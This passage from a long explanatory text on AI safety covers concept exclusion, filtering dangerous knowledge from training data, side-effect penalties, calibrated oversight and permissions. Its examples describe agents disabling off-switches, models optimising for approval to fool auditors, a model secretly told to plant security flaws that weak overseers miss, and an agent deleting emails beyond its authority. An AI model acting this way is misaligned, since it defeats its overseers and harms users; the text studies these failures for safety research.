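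### Keeping out a whole subject

If the number of concepts is a poor measure of danger, designers could exclude particular concepts instead. *Epistemic exclusion* (Yudkowsky, 2015) describes a hypothetical AI that does not model some part of reality, or models it only in a restricted way. Ideally, the AI also wouldn't want to model that part, so that it would keep the restriction if it modified itself.

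Limiting a system's concepts is difficult mainly because most facts are linked to many others. Yudkowsky asks how anyone could build an AI that predicts everything extremely well except what is in your basement. The contents of a basement affect the electricity bill, the smell in the hall and what people carry downstairs. A system that learns to predict all of these would probably build something that is technically not a model of the basement but plays the same role.

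Arithmetic provides a clearer example. Suppose a brilliant mathematical system must never find out whether 333 is prime. It has to avoid adding up the digits, because their sum, 9, shows that 333 is divisible by 3. It also needs some way to multiply 3 by 100 + 10 + 1 without noticing that the answer, 333, is not prime.

The robot in the vase example can't rebuild its missing concept, because a programmer wrote its list of facts and it doesn't learn. A robot that learned to predict whether there would be shards on the study floor would need some internal quantity that tracked the vase, even if its designers had deleted the vase concept. So when a system learns its own model, deleted concepts can come back in another form, and training for accurate predictions encourages this.

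Yudkowsky adds that exclusions may not need to be perfect in practice. It may be enough for the system to model the excluded subject badly, and the designers can accept somewhat worse predictions about other subjects. Some subjects are also easier to separate from the rest of the system's model than a basement is. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, an entry on an AI alignment wiki, notes that an AI could probably do without models of distant alien civilisations, because nobody has seen any and the rest of its model doesn't depend on them.

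A *genie* here is an AI that carries out limited tasks for its user. A *behaviourist genie* would model minds only in ways its designers had approved in advance. It could still be extremely good at physics and engineering, and the entry describes it as one of the few restrictions that might make an AI safer without making it useless. Without detailed models of minds, it would be less able to manipulate its programmers or improve its own design. It would also be less likely to simulate a person in enough detail for the simulation to suffer, a possibility known as *mindcrime*.

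It would be hard to build a system that models humans only in ways too simple to be conscious. The designers would need a class of human models that are certainly simple enough, and a reliable way to tell whenever the system was trying to model a human, even indirectly through something that humans had affected. People could approve each new subject by hand, but a system that opened one new human-modelling subject per second would need 86,400 approvals a day.

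A sceptical commenter below the entry objects that the restriction would make an AI so much less useful that people would hardly accept it for the sake of safety. The commenter also argues that if an AI is safe only as long as it doesn't think about people, something is deeply wrong with it and will probably cause trouble in another way. This second objection seems too strong, because a safeguard can be worth having even if it covers up a deeper fault. But it does suggest that designers shouldn't treat such an AI as having good goals.

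### The argument over models of people

Kumar and Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) makes a more developed case for building some AI systems without models of human values and behaviour. Its main argument concerns *independent audits*. Suppose engineers want an AI to design a new city's public transport system. They test it on data from imaginary cities, some of them strange, and its designs look sensible and come with good supporting evidence. How much should this reassure them?

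Kumar and Garrabrant would trust an AI's designs for a transport system more if the AI had no model of people. Engineers can check only whether a design looks good to them, and an AI that has learned what people approve of may have optimised for their approval at the expense of the transport system. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this with a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers, which makes the score a weaker measure of how well the student knows the subject.

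Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose half of a system's designs are good, and 90% of the good designs and 10% of the bad ones look good to the engineers. A design that looks good then has a 90% chance of being good:

$$\frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.1}=0.9$$

If the system learns what impresses engineers, perhaps 80% of its bad designs will look good. The chance that a design that passes the audit is actually good then falls to $0.45/(0.45+0.40)$, or about 53%, so passing gives hardly any evidence that the design is good.

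Leaving out human models would not completely prevent a system from producing designs that fool its engineers. Engineers who reject a bad design and then debug the system until it produces one they like also select for such designs. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this selection to be weaker, because it happens only between versions of the system and not while the system searches for a design.

Kumar and Garrabrant also consider what happens if a bug reverses the sign of a system's objective, in which case it seems better for the objective to concern abstract puzzles than human preferences. A system with a good psychological model could predict which mistakes its overseers will make and which loopholes they will miss. Human models may also bring a risk of mindcrime (harm to simulated minds). They might lead a system to create parts that act as agents with their own goals, though Kumar and Garrabrant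 think human models add only a little to this risk.

An acknowledged and serious problem with the transport example is that nobody can design a transport system without some information about where people live and when they travel. A partial answer is that a table of journeys per hour is much less useful for manipulation than a model of what persuades an engineer. A behaviourist genie could use a restricted model like the table. But even abstract puzzles contain traces of the people who designed them, and a capable system could learn from those traces.

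The exclusion also makes it hard to tell the system what people want. Explicit objectives tend to leave things out, as the build cache example showed, and a common remedy is to have the AI work out what people meant, which it can't do if it doesn't model people. The result about dropped facts applies here too. A transport-planning system with no concept of residents can't manipulate them, but it also has no reason to avoid running a line through their homes.

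Hiding people from a system also conflicts with supervising its reasoning closely. MONA rewards steps that an overseer approves of, so the system learns something about the overseer's judgement from the reward. Designers can avoid this by rewarding only results that a program can check, but they then lose the human feedback that would have guided how the system reaches those results. Kumar and Garrabrant advise choosing early between hiding people and supervising closely, because modelling humans is worth doing either very well or not at all.

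They don't regard their arguments as decisive, and mainly ask for more practical research on systems without human models. Some valuable work, such as predicting the shapes of proteins with Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, clearly doesn't need such models. It is less clear how a system that only solves well-defined technical problems would bring about a good future, since people would still have to decide how to use the solutions.

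### Removing knowledge from training data

It would probably be hard to keep a language model from learning to model humans, since people wrote most of the text it learns from. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that an AI trained in computer-generated virtual worlds would be much less likely to develop models of humans. Developers can still remove narrower subjects from a language model's training data, and several have tried.

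In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, filtering out text on biology that could help somebody make a weapon. They trained the models on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of general text, then on 50 billion tokens with more instructive and specialised material. A filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a blocklist. The strong version removed all of them, 8.42% of documents in the first phase and 9.36% in the second. The weaker version passed the flagged documents from the second phase to a classifier, which removed about half of them. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

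The filtered models did about as badly as random guessing when the researchers scored each possible answer separately, but showed no visible loss of general knowledge. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models further (*fine-tuning*) on biology papers. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Further training on harmless encyclopaedia text also undid one such safeguard, called circuit-breaking, but did not bring back the filtered knowledge.

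Ten thousand steps is still a modest attack. It took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and an attacker who can do that can probably run it for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think good data may be harder to get than computing power, since the dataset and tests they used reportedly cost more than \$200,000 to create. Their models were also fairly weak and answered only factual questions, so the study doesn't show whether a capable agent could work out the missing knowledge by reasoning or experiment.

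Filtering did not stop the models from using information supplied in the prompt. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model, write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract. Circuit-breaking, which scrambles a model's internal response to harmful text, largely prevented this, but no defence worked when the researchers fine-tuned the models and also gave them the abstracts.

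Filtering may also work less well on tendencies than on facts. Other researchers had removed toxic text from training data and found that this sometimes made models easier to trick into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a filter can remove precise scientific facts because they come from a small share of documents, whereas a model needs no rare knowledge to be rude or comply with a harmful request. If this is right, filtering would be a poor way to prevent manipulation, which relies on ordinary knowledge of people that appears almost everywhere in training data.

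A filter that works on whole documents also misses knowledge in small fragments. GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English web pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore removed individual tokens from the training data. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve related knowledge of biology. A model trained on unfiltered text would need less than 1/7,000 of the computing power to predict medical text as well as their largest token-filtered model, which had 1.8 billion parameters. It would need about 1/30 of the computing power to match the version trained with whole documents removed.

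The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, although the largest model was tiny by current standards. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. They were also easier to train to refuse medical questions than unfiltered models, so a model can apparently learn to recognise a subject it knows little about. When they did answer health questions, they were correct about a tenth as often. The practical drawback of removing a concept is that a model with no medical knowledge, though less able to plan medical harm, is also less able to notice that its own advice would cause it.

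In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI applied filtering to a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of Kimi K3 with much more reinforcement learning. The model became steadily better at hacking during development. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot traced this to security material in the general data for an intermediate training stage and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. The company removed both before releasing the model but kept the ordinary programming tasks.

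Moonshot then compared versions with and without the removal on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. The version without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 had solved 33.3%. The removal doubled the model's failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3.

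One likely reason is that hacking overlaps with ordinary programming. A model that understands a program well enough to fix a memory error can often work out how to exploit one, so removing explicit lessons on hacking leaves most of the skill in place. The test also supplied much of the information the model needed. The comparison with *Deep Ignorance* isn't exact, because Moonshot filtered the data only in the later stages of training, after K3 had learned from its original data. Filtering from the beginning might have removed more of the skill.

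The released model was still strong at programming. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, close to the 66.4% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot gave no score for the version without the removal, so it is unknown how much, if at all, the removal reduced the model's ordinary programming ability.

Filtered models can still work with documents they receive. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company running such a model only on its own servers could therefore connect it to a database of the missing knowledge for users it trusts and withhold the database from everyone else. Moonshot can't restrict access this way for a model that anyone can download, because users can supply whatever documents they like.

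## Limiting side effects through the objective

A planner with no concept of a vase can break one without detecting the damage. Designers can instead keep facts such as whether a vase is intact in the planner's model, and lower its score when its actions change them. The planner still searches as thoroughly and as far ahead as before, but plans that change more lose more points.

Nobody can list everything that should stay the same, so researchers have looked for a penalty that also covers things people forgot to list. In a scheme set out by Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, the agent's total reward at each step is

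$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\, d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $r$ is the task reward, $s_{t+1}$ is the state of the world after the action, $s'_{t+1}$ is a *baseline* state to compare it with, $d$ measures the difference between the two states, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. A penalty is more flexible than a ban. An agent forbidden to do anything irreversible can't make an omelette, because that requires breaking eggs. With a suitable $\beta$, the agent will break a few eggs to make an omelette but won't break a vase to save a little time.

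### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues measure change by what it makes impossible. Let $R(x;y)$ be the probability that an agent in state $x$ can eventually get to state $y$ if it tries. (Another version also counts how long this takes.) If the world has $n$ possible states and the baseline is state $b$, the *relative reachability* penalty for being in $x$ is the average loss of reachability over all $n$ states:

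$$d(x;b)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{y}\max\big(0,\;R(b;y)-R(x;y)\big)$$

The robot can reach the kitchen in one move through the study, breaking a vase, or in two moves by the corridor. Suppose it earns 10 for arriving, loses 1 per move and can always walk back. The robot can be in three places and the vase can be intact or broken, so there are six states. While the vase is intact, the robot can reach all six, because it could still break the vase later. Once the vase is broken, it can reach only three. If the baseline is the robot standing in the hall with the vase intact, the shortcut has a deviation of $3/6=0.5$ and the corridor has a deviation of 0.

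| Route | Reward without penalty | With $\beta=1$ | With $\beta=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the study | 9 | 8.5 | 7 |
| By the corridor | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The robot takes the corridor once $\beta$ exceeds 2. This doesn't require anyone to specify that vases matter, but the robot's model must include the vase.

A simpler measure checks only whether the agent could still get back to the baseline. It gives the maximum penalty to any irreversible change, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking a hundred. In one experiment, an agent had to push a box out of its way. It could push the box into a corner, where it would stay forever, or take a slightly longer route and push it somewhere it could still be moved. Neither push could be fully undone, so the simpler measure penalized both equally. Agents with that measure pushed the box into the corner, while agents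 with relative reachability took the longer route.

Relative reachability is still a poor measure of how much damage matters. In a house with many vases, breaking each one halves the number of states that are still reachable. The penalties for successive vases are therefore 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, and breaking the tenth adds less than 0.001.

The result is worse in the build cache example. If nobody can restore a deleted file, and a state is just a list of the files that exist, deleting the other team's large file has a deviation of 0.5, while deleting the forty stale files has a deviation of almost exactly 1. The penalty would therefore push the agent towards the harmful plan, which already had the higher reward.

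Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight and learning the weights from human feedback. This would help, but it would bring back some of the work that a general penalty was meant to avoid. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of such methods, likewise concludes that a concept of low impact should derive from values, since it has to depend on the features of the world that people care about.

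### Attainable utility preservation

*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) replaces reachable states with achievable goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, give the agent a set of auxiliary goals that it doesn't pursue. For each goal $i$, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent could still earn for that goal after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ is the action of doing nothing. The agent maximises

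$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

Suppose one auxiliary goal is to put flowers in the vase, another is to return to the hall, and each is worth 10 if the robot does nothing. If we ignore any effect of walking on these values, breaking the vase reduces the value of the flower goal to 0 and leaves the other at 10. The penalty is then $\lambda\times 10/20$, or half of $\lambda$.

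The auxiliary goals don't need to resemble what the designers want. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random, and in one small grid as few as five were enough to prevent the side effect. They argue that this works because different goals often depend on the same things. Damaging expensive factory equipment, for example, makes it harder to manufacture almost anything, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue random goals will usually preserve its ability to pursue the right one.

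AUP penalises increases in what an agent can achieve as well as decreases. Suppose an agent expects its operators to switch it off unless it disables the switch. It can't achieve anything once it is off, so disabling the switch increases what it can achieve compared with doing nothing. A penalty on any change discourages this, but a penalty on decreases alone would allow it. The drawback is that AUP also penalises useful work that increases what the agent can achieve. Freeing 7,000 MB of disk space, for example, helps with every goal that needs disk space.

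### Compared with what?

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that a baseline here is a reference for measuring change, not a standard of good performance. The obvious baseline is the starting state, which works if only the agent changes the world. Krakovna and colleagues built a small simulated sushi restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. The agent only has to reach a certain square, which it can do just as quickly without touching the dish. With the starting state as the baseline, agents penalised by relative reachability or attainable utility took the dish off the belt, because the starting state would become unreachable once the customer ate it.

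The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would now be in if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent leaves it alone. But this baseline can give the agent a reason to undo its own work. In another test, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls off the end. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. Agents with most versions of the penalty collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Similarly, if the disk in the build cache example would otherwise have filled up, an agent could free some space, collect its reward and then fill the disk with junk. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) had already warned that an agent might restore the default outcome after reaching its goal.

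The *stepwise inaction baseline* avoids both failures. At each step, it compares the agent's action with doing nothing from that moment on. The agent pays for a change once, when it makes it, and has no reason to reverse it later. Turner and colleagues tested five small environments, in which an agent should:

- avoid pushing a crate into a corner,
- avoid bumping into a person,
- let its operators switch it off,
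- leave a rescued vase off the belt, and
- leave alone a pallet that is moving towards a person.

| Penalty | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | fails | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| AUP, starting state | passes | passes | fails | passes | fails |
| AUP, inaction | passes | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| AUP, stepwise, decreases only | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
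| Relative reachability, inaction | passes | passes | fails | fails | passes |
| AUP, stepwise, any change | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |

These results depend more on the choice of baseline than on AUP itself. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and penalised any change. Implementation details also affect the results. Krakovna and colleagues found that agents with the starting-state baseline left the off-switch alone, whereas the corresponding version of AUP disabled it.

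The stepwise baseline also needs lookahead, because some actions cause damage only later. An agent that puts a vase on the belt has changed very little after one step, and by the time the vase breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. For the off-switch, suppose the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, with a discount factor of 0.996. Disabling the switch is worth $1/(1-0.996)=250$. Waiting one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step, so the difference is only 1. The planning version of AUP therefore simulates several idle steps after each option, enough to compare an agent that is still running with one that is off. A version that learned without a model of the environment couldn't do this, and it disabled the switch.

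Doing nothing can also be a harmful default. If an agent driving a car on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee on the seats changes nothing, so the agent receives no penalty for it. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better default, such as following the road, but say that it is hard to define one for all tasks. The stepwise baseline also removes a good reason for an agent to undo its accidents. If the agent knocks over a chair, the baseline compares its next action with leaving the chair on the floor, and under AUP, picking it up may count as a further change.

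### A larger game

Computing relative reachability exactly requires knowing how reachable every state is from every other, which is impractical for anything bigger than a small grid. AUP needs only one learned function per auxiliary goal. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of cells grow and die by themselves. The agent earned reward for creating or removing cells of certain colours. The researchers separately measured how much it disturbed green patterns, which did not affect its reward.

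The agent had a single auxiliary goal, which was learned from experience. It wandered at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what it saw into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. In the hardest task, where new cells appeared at random, the AUP agent caused 61% fewer side effects than an agent without a penalty and earned 11% more reward. The results were weaker in a task of removing red cells, where AUP prevented 25% of the side effects, and in a task with many green cells, where it prevented 37% but earned less reward.

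A cruder penalty, which counted the cells that differed from the start, prevented more side effects than AUP in two of the three tasks where nothing changed by itself. In the task with randomly appearing cells, an agent with this penalty usually earned no reward, which is the sushi problem on a larger scale. Turner and colleagues suspect that AUP's penalty happened to guide learning in a useful direction, which could explain why a restricted agent earned more than an unrestricted one. If so, the extra reward may not carry over to other games.

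Raising the final penalty weight $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and raising it further made the agent stop moving entirely. Turner and colleagues could look for a good value because they could measure the side effects. Their method also restrains only the policy the agent has learned, so the agent can still do serious damage during training.

### Adjusting the penalty during use

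Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust $\lambda$ while the system is working. Their method, *Calibrated Collective Oversight* (CCO), also replaces AUP's auxiliary goals with *overseers*, which can be anything that gives an action a numerical score, such as a small language model that reviews code. For each candidate action $a$, the penalty adds up how differently the overseers score it from a cautious baseline action $a_0$:

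$$\Delta(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|q_i(s,a)-q_i(s,a_0)\right|$$

The system then takes the action with the highest value of $U(s,a)-\lambda_t\Delta(s,a)$, where $U$ is the main agent's own score. Afterwards it learns the loss $\ell_t$, a number from 0 (no violation) to 1, and updates

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta(\ell_t-\alpha),$$

where $\alpha$ is the violation rate that the designers will accept and $\eta$ is the step size.

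With a 5% target and $\eta=0.3$, a violation raises $\lambda$ by $0.3\times 0.95=0.285$, and a safe step lowers it by $0.3\times 0.05=0.015$. Nineteen safe steps therefore cancel one violation, so $\lambda$ does not change overall if one step in 20 is a violation. More frequent violations raise $\lambda$ until the agent becomes more cautious.

The guarantee follows from this bookkeeping. Suppose the baseline action never causes a violation and the overseers score every other action at least slightly differently from it. Then there is some level $\bar\lambda$ above which the agent always takes the baseline action. From there $\lambda$ can only fall, so it never exceeds $\bar\lambda+\eta$. Adding up the updates gives a bound on the average loss over the first $n$ steps:

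$$\frac1n\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\ell_t\;\le\;\alpha+\frac{(\bar\lambda-\lambda_0)/\eta+1}{n}$$

If $\lambda$ starts at 0 and $\bar\lambda$ is 3, the second term is $11/300$ after 300 steps, so the bound is about 8.7%, and it approaches 5% as $n$ grows. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the situations, an unusually strong guarantee for a method of this kind.

Overman and Bayati tested CCO on 300 real software issues from the benchmark SWE-bench Lite. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each issue, one each with a small, medium and large allowance of work. About half the time, it received secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the most thorough patch. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each patch after seeing it with four random files from the project. The baseline was the patch with the least work.

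The last column of this table adds a comparison that isn't in the paper. It gives the expected share of issues solved by ignoring the overseers and choosing at random between the most thorough patch and the baseline, with the odds set to produce the same rate of flawed patches.

| Rule | Flawed patches accepted | Issues solved | Solved by a matching coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0.0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
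| CCO, 1% target | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| CCO, 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| CCO, 10% target | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| CCO, 25% target | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

CCO hit its targets well, so the adjustment of $\lambda$ clearly worked. But it solved only about one to four more issues out of 300 than the coin flip, which is much weaker evidence that the overseers could tell flawed patches from good ones. The comparison also leaves out the very simple rule of always accepting the medium patch, which never contained a planted flaw.

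The adjustment helped most when conditions changed. In another test, the chance of a planted flaw jumped from 20% to 80% and later fell back. With a 5% target, CCO accepted flawed patches in 6.1% of cases while the chance was high. A majority vote among the overseers, with a threshold that also adapted, accepted them in 18.2%.

The second benchmark, MACHIAVELLI, consists of text adventures in which unethical choices often earn more reward. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of Haiku 4.5 judged its options for harm, dishonesty and similar faults. In the game *Pendragon Rising*, a 10% target reduced violations from 30.0% to 8.2% and kept 76% of the reward. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, a 15% target reduced them from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward. With a 5% target, violations slightly exceeded the target in both games (6.1% and 6.2%), which the bound allows over a run of only 100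 steps. The games had no option to do nothing, so the baseline was the option with the fewest violations according to the same model that later counted them. A real deployment would seldom have such a well-informed baseline.

### Why an average does not prevent a disaster

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, and one of them destroys a company's only copy of its data. The violation rate is 0.01%, far below a 5% target. The loss can't exceed 1, so the disaster raises $\lambda$ by 0.285, as much as a minor violation with a loss of 1. The next 19 safe steps cancel the increase.

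A long run of safe steps also makes the system less cautious. In the SWE-bench test, such a run lowers $\lambda$ to zero, its minimum, and the agent then picks whichever action it scores highest, even if all ten overseers object. In the general version of the algorithm, $\lambda$ can become negative, which turns the penalty into a bonus for departing from the baseline.

Setting the target $\alpha$ to 0 doesn't remove the problem. Safe steps then no longer lower $\lambda$, but in the example above the bound still allows up to 11 violations before the agent becomes cautious enough. Starting with $\lambda$ at $\bar\lambda$ would prevent them, but the agent would then take the baseline action every time. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that CCO is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes and recommend combining it with monitoring of individual actions. CCO is better suited to frequent mistakes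 that people can repair, such as badly formatted code.

### Ignoring reward that flows through a protected variable

An agent penalized for doing damage will still do it if the reward is high enough. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose an objective under which a particular kind of damage brings no reward. This suits things such as a person's political beliefs, which designers don't want an agent to manipulate for its own ends, even though they can't say which beliefs would be best.

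In their example, a robot wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1. The short way would earn 10, but somebody is standing on the path next to a river, and the robot can get past only by pushing them in. Let $A$ be the robot's plan, $Z$ the person's position and $U$ the reward. The causal diagram has two routes from the plan to the reward:

$$A\rightarrow U\qquad\text{and}\qquad A\rightarrow Z\rightarrow U$$

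The robot has a control incentive over the person's position, $Z$, because its plan can change $Z$ and $Z$ affects its reward. An ordinary agent chooses the plan $a$ with the highest $U(a,Z(a))$, where $Z(a)$ is where the person ends up under that plan. A *path-specific objective* uses $U(a,Z(\bar a))$ instead, where $\bar a$ is a default action such as waiting. This scores each plan as if it had no effect on the person.

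| Plan | Ordinary reward, $U(a,Z(a))$ | Path-specific reward, $U(a,Z(\bar a))$ |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | 1 | 1 |
| Push the person, then take the short way | 10 | 0 |

In the second calculation, the person is still on the path after the push, so the short way remains blocked and the robot takes the long way round. Making the ice cream worth 1,000 would not change the robot's choice, but a reward that large could easily outweigh a fixed penalty.

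The robot still responds to where the person really is, so if they fall into the river by themselves, it takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues also tested a robot that acted at random 10% of the time. When it pushed the person in by accident, it took the short way and collected the 10. They consider this flexibility desirable in many cases. But the robot has no reason to pull the person out, though most people would expect it to.

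They also simulated a service that recommends articles to ten types of users. Each click earns the service reward and makes the user more loyal, and users gradually become more interested in whatever the service shows them. The service can therefore gain by making users' tastes more predictable. The researchers protected users' preferences but not their loyalty, since a service may reasonably win loyalty by serving users well. The path-specific objective slowed the drift in preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time.

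The path-specific objective removed the recommender's incentive to change the simulated users' preferences, but those preferences still drifted. Even a recommender that chose articles at random changed them somewhat, because the users always grew fonder of what they saw. An accurate recommender changed them faster because it kept showing users the topics they already liked.

The method also fails to protect the vase. The robot gets no reward from breaking it, so a path-specific objective would still send the robot through the study. Farquhar and colleagues call a variable *stable* if actions that don't aim at it are unlikely to harm it, and their method is safe only for stable variables. They compare stability to a website's requirement that people type a repository's name before deleting it, which prevents accidental deletion but not deliberate deletion. Path-specific objectives address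 deliberate interference but not accidents. An impact penalty discourages both, so the two methods could work together.

The objective is also hard to calculate because it depends on the reward the robot would get if it pushed the person and the person stayed in place, which never happens. For plans longer than one step, experiments generally can't measure this reward, although a simulator can calculate it. Without a simulator, designers have to approximate it, for instance by freezing the protected variable at its current value. They also need a causal diagram that separates the protected variable from everything else, and a way to observe that variable, which is hard for something like a belief.

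### When nobody can observe the whole state

Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, argues that impact measures work only in fairly simple environments such as small grids, because they require somebody to observe the state of the world. Agents that use the internet or deal with people see only a tiny part of that state. Osogami proposes counting actions instead of measuring their effects. An agent could take up to $T$ actions in a row without supervision once there was good evidence that all sequences of $T-1$ actions were very safe.

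Actions are easier to observe than their consequences, and a cap would limit how much damage can build up. But the proposal assumes that designers have already excluded actions that are dangerous on their own. A cap would not prevent the deletion in the build cache example, which takes a single command.

*Low impact agency* raises the further problem that when an agent's learned model of the world becomes more detailed, an impact measure defined on the old version may no longer mean the same thing. An agent could also get around the measure by tampering with it or with the model, so a penalty needs some other protection before it can restrain a capable system.

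CCO partly answers the objection, because it doesn't need a model of the environment and its overseers can judge a patch after seeing only four files. But the overseers must notice something about a harmful action, and somebody must find out afterwards whether it did harm. Overman and Bayati show that the $\lambda$ needed for safety is at most $B/\kappa$, where $B$ is the largest advantage in $U$ that any action has over the baseline and $\kappa$ is the smallest penalty on any harmful action. If $B$ is 0.5 and $\kappa$ is 1, a $\lambda$ of 0.5 is enough, which takes two violations to reach with the settings above. If the overseers barely notice the harm and $\kappa$ is 0.01, the bound rises to 50, which would take about 175 violations in a row to reach. By then the agent would also reject almost any harmless action that looked slightly unusual. If the overseers don't know that another team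 needs a file, they may score its deletion the same as the baseline. The penalty is then zero, and the guarantee no longer applies.

Software is a more promising setting than the world at large because computers can record what changed. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) defines *collateral damage* as changes to stored data that an agent makes during an ordinary task without the user's authorisation. Its benchmark of 201 tasks checks for these changes automatically. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) similarly tests coding agents on harmless requests. Frontier agents completed over 95.1% of the tasks on average, but only 37.0% of their runs succeeded without causing unintended harm. However, measuring damage in a test is easier than predicting it before an agent acts. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that research on language-model agents has mostly dealt with side effects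 at the evaluation stage.

*POLAR* (2026) comes closer to a reachability measure for such agents. It uses a list of relations between tools to calculate whether an agent can undo a sequence of actions. An action with an exact inverse gets full credit. An action that another can only partly make up for gets less, so a refund that leaves the customer 10% short would reduce the credit by a tenth. Some actions get credit only under certain conditions. A deletion, for example, might get credit only while a backup exists. Actions that use something up for good, or that have effects outside the system, get none. This method avoids having to observe every state, but somebody has to describe the tools correctly. It also measures only whether people can repair the damage, so it leaves out how much harm occurs before they notice.

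*Revisable by Design* (2026) discusses agents whose users change their instructions halfway through a task. It argues that a better planner can avoid irreversible actions, but that once the agent has taken an action with no exact inverse, no improvement to the planner, the prompt or the language model makes it easier to correct. Only different tools or workflows can do that, for example by adding ways to undo an action or by leaving irreversible steps until last. The build cache could keep deleted files for a week in case somebody needs them, but the agent would then free no disk space until the week was over.

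## Limiting what actions can reach through permissions and sandboxes

Reversible tools limit the damage after an agent makes a mistake. Designers can also block the agent's access to most of what it could damage. *Intervention scope* is how much of the world a system's actions can change, directly or through their consequences. Software outside the model can limit the direct changes even if nobody understands how the model plans.

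Most such controls follow the principle of *least privilege*, under which a program gets only the permissions its task requires. Designers can also run the program in a *sandbox*, an environment isolated from other systems. In the build cache example, they could let the agent list and delete files in the cache but give it no internet connection and no access to email or source code. This would prevent many harms, but the agent could still delete the other team's file.

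### Authority and access

An agent's *access* is what it can do, and its *authority* is what somebody asked or allowed it to do. Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, writes $P$ for the actions a platform permits and $D\subseteq P$ for those the agent's assignment covers. The agent exceeds its authority when it changes something through an action in $P\setminus D$, one that is permitted but outside its assignment.

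Access controls enforce $P$, while $D$ often exists only in a request, a ticket or a team's habits. An engineer who can restart any service in a company still isn't supposed to restart another team's service without asking. Companies usually grant permissions by role and change them slowly, whereas assignments can change every hour. Kanchi concludes that companies can't realistically shrink $P$ to fit each task.

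Exceeding authority doesn't always cause further harm. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent which emails she could delete. The agent makes a list but also deletes some of the emails. The deleted emails are promotions, so she loses nothing important, but she had asked only for suggestions. With the same access and slightly worse judgement, the agent could have deleted something she needed. Such cases seem common among reported failures. Of the 695 cases of failed interaction between people and agents in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), 261 involve an agent going beyond what the user asked.

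### One tool call through the Azure SRE Agent

Site reliability engineering (SRE) is the work of keeping online services running. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent does some of this work with a language model that can run code and change live systems. In August 2026, Microsoft engineers Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal described the agent's controls in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*.

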